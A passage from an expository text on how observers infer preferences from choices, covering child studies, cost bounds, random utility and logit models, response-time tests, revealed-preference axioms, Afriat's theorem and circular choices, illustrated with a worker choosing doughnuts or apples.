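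Unlike most observers, the students could compare many choices side by side. In six experiments with 10,092 American adults, Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, found that people underestimate the effect of the number of options when predicting how much somebody else likes a chosen one. Misbach (2026), in *Choice Context Matters*, an article from VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six. They became far more sensitive to the number when the researchers prompted them to compare sets of different sizes. People can evidently take rejected options into account, but they often don't think to. Mara's colleague has seen only one choice at one counter, so nothing prompts the comparison.

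### Children and unlikely selections

Young children also consider what a chooser could have taken. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet taking five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. Discs made up all, half or 18% of the toys in the box, depending on the child. Each child then tried to pick the toy Squirrel liked from a disc, a toy of the other kind and a new toy. They all did the task twice, with different toys. As Lucas and colleagues report, children picked the kind Squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times out of two when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half of the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%.

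This order matches the arithmetic. If Squirrel didn't care which toys he took, the chance of his taking five discs in a row would be 1 in 32 from the half-and-half box and roughly 1 in 5,300 from the box with few discs. A strong liking for discs would make either result likely. When the box holds only discs, Squirrel has to take discs regardless of his preference.

Picking at random among three toys would give an average of 0.67, so the children who saw only discs may have inferred that Squirrel liked them slightly, although their average did not differ significantly from chance. Lucas and colleagues point out that this inference would make sense if the children thought Squirrel could have left the toys alone. Mara could also have walked past the counter, so her taking a doughnut is some evidence that she likes doughnuts better than nothing.

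Younger children showed a similar pattern. In an experiment by Ma and Xu that Lucas and colleagues describe, 16-month-olds watched an adult choose a boring toy six times. The children later offered the adult a boring toy 44% of the time when plenty of more exciting toys had been available, compared with 9% when the boring toy had been the only option.

### What the chooser paid

An observer can learn more from a choice that cost something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, define the utility of an act as its reward minus its cost, or U = R − C. If Mara took the doughnut because it had the higher utility, then

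R(doughnut) − R(apple) ≥ C(doughnut) − C(apple).

If the doughnut cost $2 and the apple was free, the doughnut must have been worth at least $2 more to her than the apple. The extra cost is a lower bound on the strength of her preference. If she would have refused to pay $3, then $3 is an upper bound.

The same inequality shows that choosing the cheaper option can reveal little about what a person prefers. If the doughnut was free and the apple cost $2, the lower bound is −$2. Mara may have valued the apple up to $2 more than the doughnut and still chosen the doughnut because of the price.

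Effort, time and danger can take the place of money. *Dangerous Ground*, a paper on infants' understanding of risk, mentions a parent who runs along a cliff after a child. The parent evidently values the child's safety more than avoiding the danger. But the observer has to know how much the chooser minds the effort, time or danger. Mara's ten-minute walk to a bakery shows very little about how much she values her doughnut if she enjoys the walk. Noise also makes the bound uncertain, since she may have paid $2 in a moment of weakness.

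Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether infants infer what someone prefers from how much effort they make to reach it. They showed 80 ten-month-olds animations in which a character could go to either of two others. In one version, it jumped a low barrier to reach a square character but turned back at a medium barrier. To reach a triangular character, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back only at a high one. When it later stood between the two on level ground, the infants looked longer if it went to the square, which the researchers take as a sign of surprise. Across three experiments, using barriers, ramps and gaps, the infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the one it had made less effort to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other.

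The character had reached each of the others equally often and with the same show of enthusiasm, so the infants could judge only by the effort it took to reach them. Looking time is an indirect measure of what an infant expects, but the effect appeared with three different obstacles, which makes it less likely that the infants were reacting only to height or distance.

### What one choice leaves open

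Even if the colleague does all the arithmetic correctly, Mara's reason may still be unclear. If a desire for sugar and a desire for something filling would each lead her to take the doughnut 73 times in 100, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and her choice should not change the colleague's opinion about which desire she had.

For the same reason, the colleague can't say how Mara would rank a muffin, which nobody offered her. It could come above the doughnut, below the apple or between them. If she chose the doughnut because it was sweet, she would probably prefer a sweet muffin to the apple too, but the colleague would be guessing at her reason.

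The colleague also can't be very sure what Mara will do tomorrow. If there is a 73% chance that she prefers doughnuts, and her preference doesn't change overnight, the chance that she takes a doughnut again is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%.

We also mostly don't know how strong her preference is, unless she paid something. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, imagine asking Anne and Bob whether they would rather have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, but Anne may have found the question easy while Bob was nearly indifferent. A choice can also show which option someone likes best without showing that they like it at all. Someone who picks shock X over shocks A and B probably finds X the mildest, though all three may be very painful.

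More choices would help show how strong a preference is, if the observer looks at how consistent they are. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more often than A, but 86% of the children inferred that it liked A better.

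## Allowing for noise in repeated choices

Suppose the colleague puts out the same doughnuts and apples on 100 mornings, and Mara takes a doughnut on 73 and an apple on 27. Her preference might have reversed every few days, but more likely it stayed the same while something else varied. *Noise* is variation in choice between the same options that doesn't come from a lasting change in preference. The colleague can't work out what Mara prefers without assuming something about the noise, and different assumptions can give opposite answers.

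### How often people switch

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran an early experiment on this at Harvard in 1949. Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* how they gave each of ten students and five National Guardsmen $1 at the start of each session and offered them gambles on poker dice. A player who accepted a gamble rolled five dice, won a stated prize for beating the hand on a card, and otherwise lost five cents. When Mosteller and Nogee repeated an offer, a player might accept it one time and refuse it another.

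They therefore treated a player as indifferent to a gamble if the player accepted it half the time. By finding the prize that made a player indifferent at various odds, they could work out the utility of different sums of money. At even odds, for example, winning the prize had to be as good as losing five cents was bad. The method worked for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic to fit any curve. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that the players didn't always take the option with the higher estimated utility, but took it more often the larger the difference in utility.

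People also switch when they know a question is about to come back. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 10 tokens on two faces and 90 on the other two, while the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 (20 tokens were worth $1). Each of ten questions came up three times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would return. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Later the students knowingly answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and 71% still switched at least once. The researchers paid for only one randomly selected round, so nobody could gain by collecting a mixture of lotteries.

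Almost all the switching happened in four questions that the researchers had designed to be hard, with neither option clearly better. When the repeats were far apart, 39% to 51% of students switched on each of these, compared with at most 6% on any of the other six. Students also switched on questions that didn't involve gambling. In a follow-up with 47 students, 34% switched between "$12 today and $10 in two weeks" and "$3 today and $22 in two weeks" when the same question came up three times in a row. In another, 42% of 57 students switched between an equal and an unequal way of dividing money among three people.

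These figures count anyone who switched even once, so they overstate how erratic people are. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) had 103 participants in Zurich choose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times. All but three participants switched on at least one pair, but 81% of the time a participant made the same choice from a pair all four times.

### The random utility model

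A *random utility model* gives each option a fixed utility and adds a random amount, ε, every time the person chooses:

U(doughnut) = u(doughnut) + ε₁

U(apple) = u(apple) + ε₂

Mara takes whichever has the higher total that morning. The random amounts average zero, so her underlying preference depends only on the fixed parts. If these are 2 for the doughnut and 1 for the apple, she still takes the apple whenever its random amount exceeds the doughnut's by more than 1. The smaller the gap between the fixed parts, the less noise it takes to reverse her choice, which fits the pattern among the poker players.

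The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced a model of this kind in 1927 to measure sensations. People comparing the same two lights don't always pick the same one as brighter, and Thurstone ranked the lights by which one people picked more than half the time. In the usual version of his model, the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The difference between two normal random amounts is also normal, so if σ is its standard deviation,

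P(doughnut) = Φ((u(doughnut) − u(apple)) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Economists call this the *probit* model. Since Φ(0.61) is 0.73, Mara's choices imply that the doughnut is ahead by about 0.61 standard deviations of the noise.

The *logit* model uses a slightly different curve with a simpler formula:

P(doughnut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(doughnut) − u(apple)) / s)).

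Here s is the scale of the noise, whose standard deviation is about 1.8 times s. Solving for the utility difference gives

(u(doughnut) − u(apple)) / s = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

Mara's choosing the doughnut 73 times in 100 therefore implies a utility difference of about s. The exp(U) rule used in the one-choice calculation is the same model with s set to 1.

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached this formula in 1959 by giving each option a positive weight and making the chance of choosing it equal to its share of the total weight. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had used the same rule in 1952 to rank items that judges compared two at a time. With weights of 2.7 for the doughnut and 1 for the apple, the doughnut's share is 2.7/3.7, or 73%. The logarithms of the weights are 1 and 0, the utilities in the logit model when s is 1.

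Either model can predict choices the colleague has never seen. Suppose Mara also takes the apple over a rice cake 73% of the time. If the noise has the same shape and scale for every pair, the logit model predicts that she would take the doughnut over the rice cake 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. It would take thousands of choices to tell those figures apart, so it rarely matters which model an observer uses.

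A hundred mornings don't determine the utility difference very precisely. Someone who chooses doughnuts anywhere from about 64% to 82% of the time in the long run could easily choose them on 73 mornings out of 100. In the logit model, the two ends of that range correspond to utility differences of 0.6 and 1.5.

### Weak preferences and strong noise

Even with unlimited mornings, the colleague would learn only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise. Multiplying both by the same number changes nothing that anyone can see in the choices:

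| Utility difference | Scale of the noise (s) | Share of doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 62% |

The first two rows could describe a calm person who mildly likes doughnuts and a distracted person who strongly likes them. In the last two rows, both people have the same utility difference, but an observer who assumed equal noise would conclude that one liked doughnuts much more than the other.

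Researchers run into the same problem when they compare theories. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer cite a case in which David Buschena and David Zilberman analysed a set of choices between gambles. Alternatives to expected utility fitted the choices better when Buschena and Zilberman assumed that the noise was the same for every pair of gambles, but lost their advantage when the noise was allowed to vary from pair to pair. An observer who makes the wrong assumption about noise can therefore attribute an unusual preference to someone who only found certain questions harder.

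A share of choices can also come from many people. If 100 employees each choose once and 73 take a doughnut, the same formulas give the same utility difference. But the employees may all be like Mara, or 73 of them may always take doughnuts and 27 always apples. In the second case, no employee's choices are noisy, and the utility difference doesn't describe any of them. The colleague would have to watch the same people choose more than once to tell these cases apart.

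### Options that are hard to compare

The amount of noise often depends on the pair of options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that a comparison is difficult when a person has to weigh large advantages against large disadvantages. They illustrate this with three phone plans. The last column below gives the monthly cost to a household that uses 12 gigabytes of data:

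| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 |
| B | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 |
| C | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |

Almost anyone can see that B is better than A, because it costs five cents more in fees and saves $12 on data. Plan C saves slightly more than B does, but the household has to set an extra $21.05 in fees against $34.20 less for data. Shubatt and Yang measure how easy a comparison is by dividing the overall difference in value by the sum of the separate differences, ignoring their signs:

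A against B: 11.95 / (0.05 + 12.00) ≈ 0.99

A against C: 13.15 / (21.05 + 34.20) ≈ 0.24.

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, and near 0 when large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. In their model, people are more likely to choose the better option when the ratio is higher. Households would then choose B over A more reliably than C over A. An observer who assumed that both choices were equally noisy would infer that households valued B more than C, although C is $1.20 cheaper.

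Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on three large sets of choices. In one set, the researchers had fixed in advance how much each feature was worth to the participants, so they knew which option was better. Participants were more than four times as likely to choose the worse option, and to give inconsistent answers, in the hardest comparisons as in the easiest.

In another recent experiment, *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 participants seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, one number on the left and one on the right, and asked which side had the higher average. The researchers varied which numbers appeared together but kept the same numbers on each side, so each side's average stayed the same. Participants were most accurate when the two numbers in each pair were close. The pairing would have made no difference if people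 had worked out a value for each side before comparing them.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficulty makes a choice between two options noisier without favouring either, so the option a person chooses more often is still the better one. Other kinds of noise can lead a person to choose the worse option more often.

### When the majority points the wrong way

Suppose Mara has a mild liking for doughnuts on most mornings, but on some mornings her stomach is upset and the thought of one is horrible. Let x be the doughnut and y the apple, and suppose that the utility of x minus the utility of y is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. She then takes the doughnut 60% of the time. But the average difference is

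0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2,

so the apple has the higher average utility. An observer who used the probit or logit model would get the preference backwards, because both models assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to favour the doughnut by any given amount as to favour the apple by that amount.

No majority is large enough to rule this out. If the doughnut's utility minus the apple's is +1 on 99 mornings in 100 and −100 on the other, Mara almost always takes the doughnut, but the apple has a slightly higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer state the general result, which specialists already knew: without some assumption about the noise, how often someone chooses each of two options doesn't show which has the higher average utility.

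Their own example shows that asymmetric noise can arise naturally. A person whose attitude to risk varies evenly over a range chooses between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. In cautious moods, the gamble seems somewhat worse than the certain payment, but in bold moods it can seem far better. The person takes the gamble only 40% of the time, although its average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the certain payment.

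It's debatable whether the average is Mara's preference. For predicting what she will take tomorrow, the majority of her choices is the better guide, and it points to a doughnut. The average matters more to an office manager who has to order her the same snack every morning, since apples would leave her slightly better off overall. That claim about apples assumes that utilities can be compared across mornings, so that her aversion on a bad morning is twice as strong as her liking on a good one.

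### What response times add

Response times give the colleague some evidence about how strong Mara's preference was each morning. People usually decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. In a 1937 study of favourite colours, participants were slower to choose between colours they liked about equally. People also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close.

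Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer build this regularity into the random utility model. On each occasion, the sign of the utility difference determines what the person takes, and its size determines how long the decision takes. A bigger difference always means a faster decision, but the observer doesn't need to know how much faster. Let p be the share of choices that go to x. Let Fx(t) be the fraction of the x choices that the person makes within t seconds, and Fy(t) the same fraction for the y choices. By their first theorem, the person prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if

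Fy(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × Fx(t) for every time t.

If the left side is also strictly smaller at some t, the preference for x is strict.

The condition is easier to understand as a running count. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p turns it into a requirement that, whatever time limit the observer sets, the person has chosen x at least as often as y among the decisions made within that limit. The proof then takes three steps:

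1. The decisions made within t seconds are the ones where the utility difference was larger than some amount, in either direction.
2. If x is level or ahead at every time limit, the fastest choice of x is at least as fast as the fastest choice of y, the second fastest at least as fast as the second fastest, and so on. In each of these pairs, x was therefore ahead by at least as much as y was.
3. Any choices of x left over after this pairing only add to the total in favour of x. The average difference can't be negative.

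Now apply this to Mara's 60 doughnuts and 40 apples. Suppose that a difference of 1 takes her six seconds to resolve and a difference of 2 takes three. Her doughnut choices are then slow and her apple choices are quick:

| Time limit | Doughnuts so far | Apples so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 40 |
| 6 seconds | 60 | 40 |

At four seconds Fy is 1 and Fx is 0, so the condition would require 1 ≤ 1.5 × 0, which is false. The quick apple choices stop the colleague from concluding that Mara prefers doughnuts. (The theorem strictly applies to utility differences that vary smoothly and without gaps. Using only two values keeps the arithmetic short.)

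The colleague can't conclude that she prefers apples either, because by six seconds doughnut choices outnumber apple choices. The times show that her preference was stronger on apple mornings, but not how much stronger. If the differences were +1 and −1.2 instead of +1 and −2, the order of the times would be the same, but the average would favour the doughnut by 0.12. If the times were reversed, with doughnuts in three seconds and apples in six, apple choices would never outnumber doughnut choices, and the colleague could infer that she prefers doughnuts.

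The condition is easier to meet when one option has a large majority. At 90 choices to 10, Fy(t) can be up to nine times as large as Fx(t), so the conclusion can hold even if the rarer choices are much faster. If the noise is symmetric, the preferred option always passes the test given enough data, so an observer who believes in the logit model loses nothing by also checking the times.

With symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that the person has never had to choose between. If Mara is slow to choose a doughnut over a muffin but quick to choose one over an apple, the muffin is probably closer in value to the doughnut, and so better than the apple. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that, rather than average times, the observer should compare the response times within which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of the more popular option are made, where p is the share of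 all choices that go to that option. If Mara chooses the doughnut 73% of the time, this is the response time within which she makes 37% of her doughnut choices. If she chooses it 60% of the time, the fraction is 67%.

All of this depends on strength of preference affecting speed in the same way for both options. If the apples are at the far end of the counter, choosing one will take longer regardless of preference, and the doughnut may pass the test when it shouldn't. It may also pass too easily if Mara reaches for it by habit. Interruptions unrelated to her preference, such as someone saying good morning, usually do less harm. Comparing times across different pairs is riskier, because a pair like phone plans A and C might take a long time to compare even though they differ greatly in value. People also speed up with practice. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the average time for a hard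 question fell from 14.3 seconds to 7.2 by the third time it came up, even with other questions in between.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested how much response times reveal in practice. In one experiment, 61 people first had to accept or refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. That choice alone doesn't distinguish among the 44, but those who refused faster tended to dislike losses more, judging by all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43.

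The researchers also estimated people's preferences without using which options they chose. They took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, assumed the person was close to indifferent between the options, and calculated what preferences would make that true. These estimates correlated with estimates from the choices themselves at between 0.44 and 0.71. The correlation was highest for choices between money now and more money later, and lowest for one measure of how people feel about others having more than they do.

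People were also more likely to reverse slow choices. When they faced the same gamble twice, the median time for a first choice that they later reversed was 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for one that they repeated. For choices between money now and money later, where people had only three seconds to answer, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. These results support the assumption that close decisions take longer, but they don't directly test the condition in the theorem, which requires the whole distribution of times for each pair. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation between people unexplained.

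### Where the noise comes from

Mara's apples could have several causes, which the colleague can sometimes tell apart by changing how the choice comes up:

| Source of noise | What the colleague might observe |
|---|---|
| Random error | Mara switches mostly between options she likes about equally, and sometimes wants to swap what she took. |
| Changing taste | Choices a minute apart agree more than choices a week apart, and may depend on when she last ate. |
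| Deliberate randomising | She switches even when she knows the question is about to return, and may accept or pay for a coin toss. |
| Difficult comparison | She becomes more consistent when the options stay the same but their features are easier to compare. |

Random error and changing taste can both produce slow, inconsistent choices when two options are close in value. Repeating the question at different intervals helps tell them apart. If Mara's taste depends on her mood, she should usually give the same answer twice within a minute, whereas a new random error in each decision could make her answers differ at any interval.

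Agranov and Ortoleva argue that most of the switching in their experiment was deliberate. They assume that tastes don't change when the same question is repeated in a row, and that people who have just thought about a question don't start again from scratch. On those assumptions, neither changing taste nor random error can explain why 71% of the students switched. Response times give this some support. When hard questions were repeated in a row, students took a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds after that, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched in a row said they did so on purpose, often to spread their risk. Students could also pay one token to have a coin toss choose between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once.

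Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this as a general explanation of noise. They accept that some people like to randomise when an experiment draws attention to the possibility, but suggest that telling students about the repeats may have led them to think they should vary their answers. Students may also have answered faster because they already knew the lotteries. Random error could still explain the noise if people weigh up the options afresh each time, even if only briefly.

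They also criticise the distinction between hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that the hardness of a question predicted switching better than the difference in expected utility did. But the average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The hard questions were therefore also the ones with the closest average payouts, so the data can't separate the effect of hardness from the effect of closeness.

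Closeness in value can't fully explain why people switch. In another of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, students chose between 98 tokens for certain and 103 for certain, and nobody ever switched. In the question with the 10s and 90s, the average payouts differed by slightly more, 5.5 tokens, yet 45% of the students switched. Shubatt and Yang's measure of how hard lotteries are to compare can explain this difference. If we value the lotteries by their average payouts, the ratio is 1 for the first question and about 0.16 for the second.

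To test deliberate randomising more directly, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues asked their Zurich participants to choose an urn of four balls for each pair of lotteries. Each ball stood for one of the two lotteries, and a random draw would decide which one the participant got. Someone who had taken lottery A three times out of four because they wanted that mixture should have picked the urn with three A balls. Overall, the urns participants picked did not match their earlier choices. In a later experiment with 221 people, participants who could pay for a coin toss did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 never did.

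People randomise much more when they can do so explicitly and for free. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people randomise between a fixed option and a series of alternatives. Most did so in most questions, over a wide range of values. But someone who divides the chances 70 to 30 may only moderately prefer the first option.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested for this by offering 900 participants their own mixtures again. Suppose someone creates a mixture with a 70% chance of lottery A and a 30% chance of lottery B, and then has to choose between A and that mixture. If they made the mixture because they preferred it to either lottery, they should now put all the weight on it. If they have a noisy preference for A, they should lean towards A, since the mixture contains some B. Among people who had mixed the lotteries, at least 75% of the answers fitted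 a noisy preference, and less than 15% fitted a real taste for mixing. Many more possible answers count as a noisy preference, so some of that gap would appear by chance. But Adeney found that answers fitting a noisy preference were still more common than they would be if people answered randomly, and answers fitting a taste for mixing were less common.

People do seem to randomise deliberately at times, but that doesn't seem to be the usual reason they switch when a choice is repeated without warning. Mara eats what she takes every morning, so she may alternate because she likes variety. The lottery experiments removed this motive by paying for only one round. If she does like variety, she should be more likely to take an apple the day after a doughnut than the day after an apple, and giving her a doughnut every day would leave her worse off than letting her alternate.

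## Testing whether choices agree with one another

A single choice can't reveal an inconsistency, because some ranking of the options always fits it. When Mara takes a doughnut rather than an apple, an observer can say that she ranks doughnuts higher, and could have said the opposite if she had taken the apple. It takes several choices to test whether one ranking fits them all.

If Mara takes the doughnut over the apple and the apple over a rice cake, then from the utilities that fit those choices we can predict that she will also take the doughnut over the rice cake. If she takes the rice cake instead, no utilities fit all three choices, because the doughnut's would have to be higher than the apple's, the apple's higher than the rice cake's, and the rice cake's higher than the doughnut's. Her choices form a circle, as Maurice's seemed to, so they are not *transitive*.

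The traditional argument for transitivity is that circular preferences cost money. If Mara will pay a cent each time to swap what she has for something she prefers, she will swap the doughnut for the rice cake, the rice cake for the apple, and the apple for the doughnut. She then has the doughnut she started with and three cents less.

### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is Samuelson's condition that someone who takes x when y is available never takes y when x is available. (This version is for people who always take exactly one option.) Mara's circular choices satisfy the axiom because each pair came up only once. But if the colleague puts out all three snacks at once, Mara will break the axiom whichever one she takes, because she has already turned down each snack for one of the others.

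When an observer has seen a choice from every possible menu, the weak axiom is therefore enough. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) explains that the axiom then guarantees that the revealed preference is a complete and transitive ranking and that this ranking accounts for the choices. If the axiom fails, at least one of these guarantees fails too, but the axiom doesn't show which. Mara's choices go in a circle, so no ranking accounts for them. Another person might take the doughnut over the apple, the apple over the rice cake and the doughnut over the rice cake, but take the apple when all three are there. That person's choices from pairs form a complete and transitive ranking, but it wrongly predicts that they will take the doughnut from the menu of three.

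An economist working from till receipts sees only some of a shopper's choices. Each receipt shows a basket of goods bought at certain prices, and the economist treats every other basket the shopper could have afforded as an option the shopper turned down. Choices can then conflict through long chains of purchases, which the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out. Suppose the shopper bought basket A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and so on down to Z. The shopper violates the axiom by buying Z when A would have cost strictly less. The condition is "strictly less" to allow for a shopper who likes two baskets equally.

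By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them. The function assigns higher utility to a basket with more in it, and each basket the shopper bought has the highest utility of any they could afford that day. So an economist can test whether any such function exists without guessing its shape.

Here is a shopper who fails the test:

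| | Apple price | Doughnut price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 3 doughnuts | $7 | $5 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 1 doughnut | $7 | $5 |

Each week, the shopper could have bought the other basket and kept $2. The first week's purchase reveals a preference for the basket with three doughnuts, and the second week's purchase reveals the opposite preference.

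Afriat's method shows why no utility function can fit. It looks for a utility for each basket, u₁ and u₂, and a positive number for each week, λ₁ and λ₂, which is roughly what one more dollar was worth to the shopper that week. These numbers must satisfy

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (5 − 7)

u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (5 − 7).

The first line makes u₂ lower than u₁, and the second makes u₁ lower than u₂.

Real shoppers often break the axiom somewhere, so economists also measure how badly. For Afriat's *efficiency index*, the economist counts a purchase as evidence only against baskets that would have cost less than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the conflict disappears. With e at 5/7, each purchase counts only against baskets that would have cost less than $5. The other basket cost exactly $5, so the conflict disappears. The shopper's index is 5/7, or about 0.71, where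 a fully consistent shopper would score 1. The choices make sense only if we suppose that the shopper was willing to waste about 29% of the budget.

The index is lenient in that breaking a circle at its weakest point is enough. If the other basket had cost $6.90 in the second week, the index would have been 0.99, even though the first week's purchase still passed up a saving of $2.

A low score also doesn't show why the choices conflict. This shopper bought more of whichever item cost more, and may have been judging quality by price. Or the shopper's tastes may have changed, or friends who love doughnuts may have visited in the first week.

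### Why passing may mean little

Some sets of choices make the test hard to fail. A shopper who picked at random, in each of the two weeks above, from the baskets that cost exactly $7 would usually pass. (This assumes the shop sells fractions of an apple.) The choices conflict only if each week's basket was also affordable in the other week. A third of each week's baskets meet that condition, so the random shopper fails 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, of the time. If prices stayed the same and only the budget grew, a shopper who spent all of it each time could never fail. Passing in either case is very weak evidence that the shopper had stable preferences.

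Choices from pairs become a demanding test quite quickly as the number of options grows. The last column shows how often someone who tossed a coin for every pair would pass:

| Options | Pairs | Possible sets of choices | Transitive sets | Coin-tosser passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2% |

If Mara's choices from three snacks are transitive, her colleague has little evidence that she wasn't choosing at random, but if she chooses from six and her choices are still transitive, she almost certainly wasn't.

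She might still be following a rule that has nothing to do with how much she likes the snacks. Always taking the first option in alphabetical order, for example, produces transitive choices. A shopper's rule of thumb can also pass the test. Suppose someone always spends half the budget on apples and half on doughnuts, without considering other combinations. At the prices above, this shopper buys 3.5 apples and 1.75 doughnuts in the first week, and the reverse in the second. Each basket would have cost $8.75 in the other week, more than the $7 budget, so the choices don't conflict. They won't conflict at any other prices either, because a shopper maximising the number of apples multiplied by the number of doughnuts would buy the same baskets.

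### Circular choices

Failing a consistency test can also mean little, because noise alone can make choices circular. In the logit model of Mara's choices, she takes the snack she prefers 73% or 88% of the time, depending on the pair. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices will form a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) about 13% of the time, even though her underlying ranking never changes.

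To show that someone's preferences are circular, an experimenter needs to find the same circle repeatedly. The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for one in 1969, using five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 across the five, while the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents. Tversky drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the bigger prize between neighbours, taking the $5 gamble over the $4.75 one, the $4.75 one over the $4.50 one, and so on. But the difference in probability between the $5 and $4 gambles is obvious, so the same person may take the $4 one. Eight students chose from every pair 20 times, and the majority choices of most of them formed such circles.

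Tversky picked the eight participants from a group of 18 because they had tended to make intransitive choices in a trial session, so his result doesn't show how common such choices are. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne cast further doubt on the result in 1985, when they reanalysed the data and found that only one of the eight departed from transitivity by more than chance could explain.

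Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a further problem in 2011. Majority choices can form a circle even when the chooser is transitive on every single occasion. Suppose Mara has one of three rankings each morning, all equally often:

- doughnut, apple, rice cake
- apple, rice cake, doughnut
- rice cake, doughnut, apple.

Suppose someone takes a doughnut over an apple, the apple over a rice cake, and the rice cake over the doughnut, each two-thirds of the time. These choices form a circle, but her ranking of the snacks may change between choices and still be transitive each time. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the circle, so if her rankings are always transitive, the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. Hers add up to exactly 200%, and only a higher total would rule out this explanation. In a new version of Tversky's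 experiment, most people's choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

It is possible to have circular preferences for a reason, however. Here are three lotteries that depend on one roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| Lottery C | $20 | $10 | $30 |

A, B and C all offer the same chances of the same prizes. But someone who takes B over A risks missing out on an extra $20, while someone who takes A over B is twice as likely to miss out, but on only $10. A person who would regret missing $20 more than twice as much as missing $10 takes A over B and, by the same reasoning, B over C and C over A, so the choices form a circle. An observer could remove the circle by counting regret as part of each outcome, but the person would still make the same three choices.

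### Do people stand by inconsistent choices?

One way to tell a mistake from a considered choice is to show people the conflict and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They began by offering rules that would choose on a participant's behalf. If a participant chose A over B and B over C, for example, the transitivity rule would pick A over C. Participants who turned a rule down would make that choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered six standard axioms in this way, along with the opposite of each, such as a rule that would pick C over A, to check that people weren't agreeing to everything.

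On average, about 85% of participants accepted the standard axioms, and about 10% accepted their opposites. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. They broke the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

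Finally, the researchers put each violation next to the rule that the participant had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

| | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

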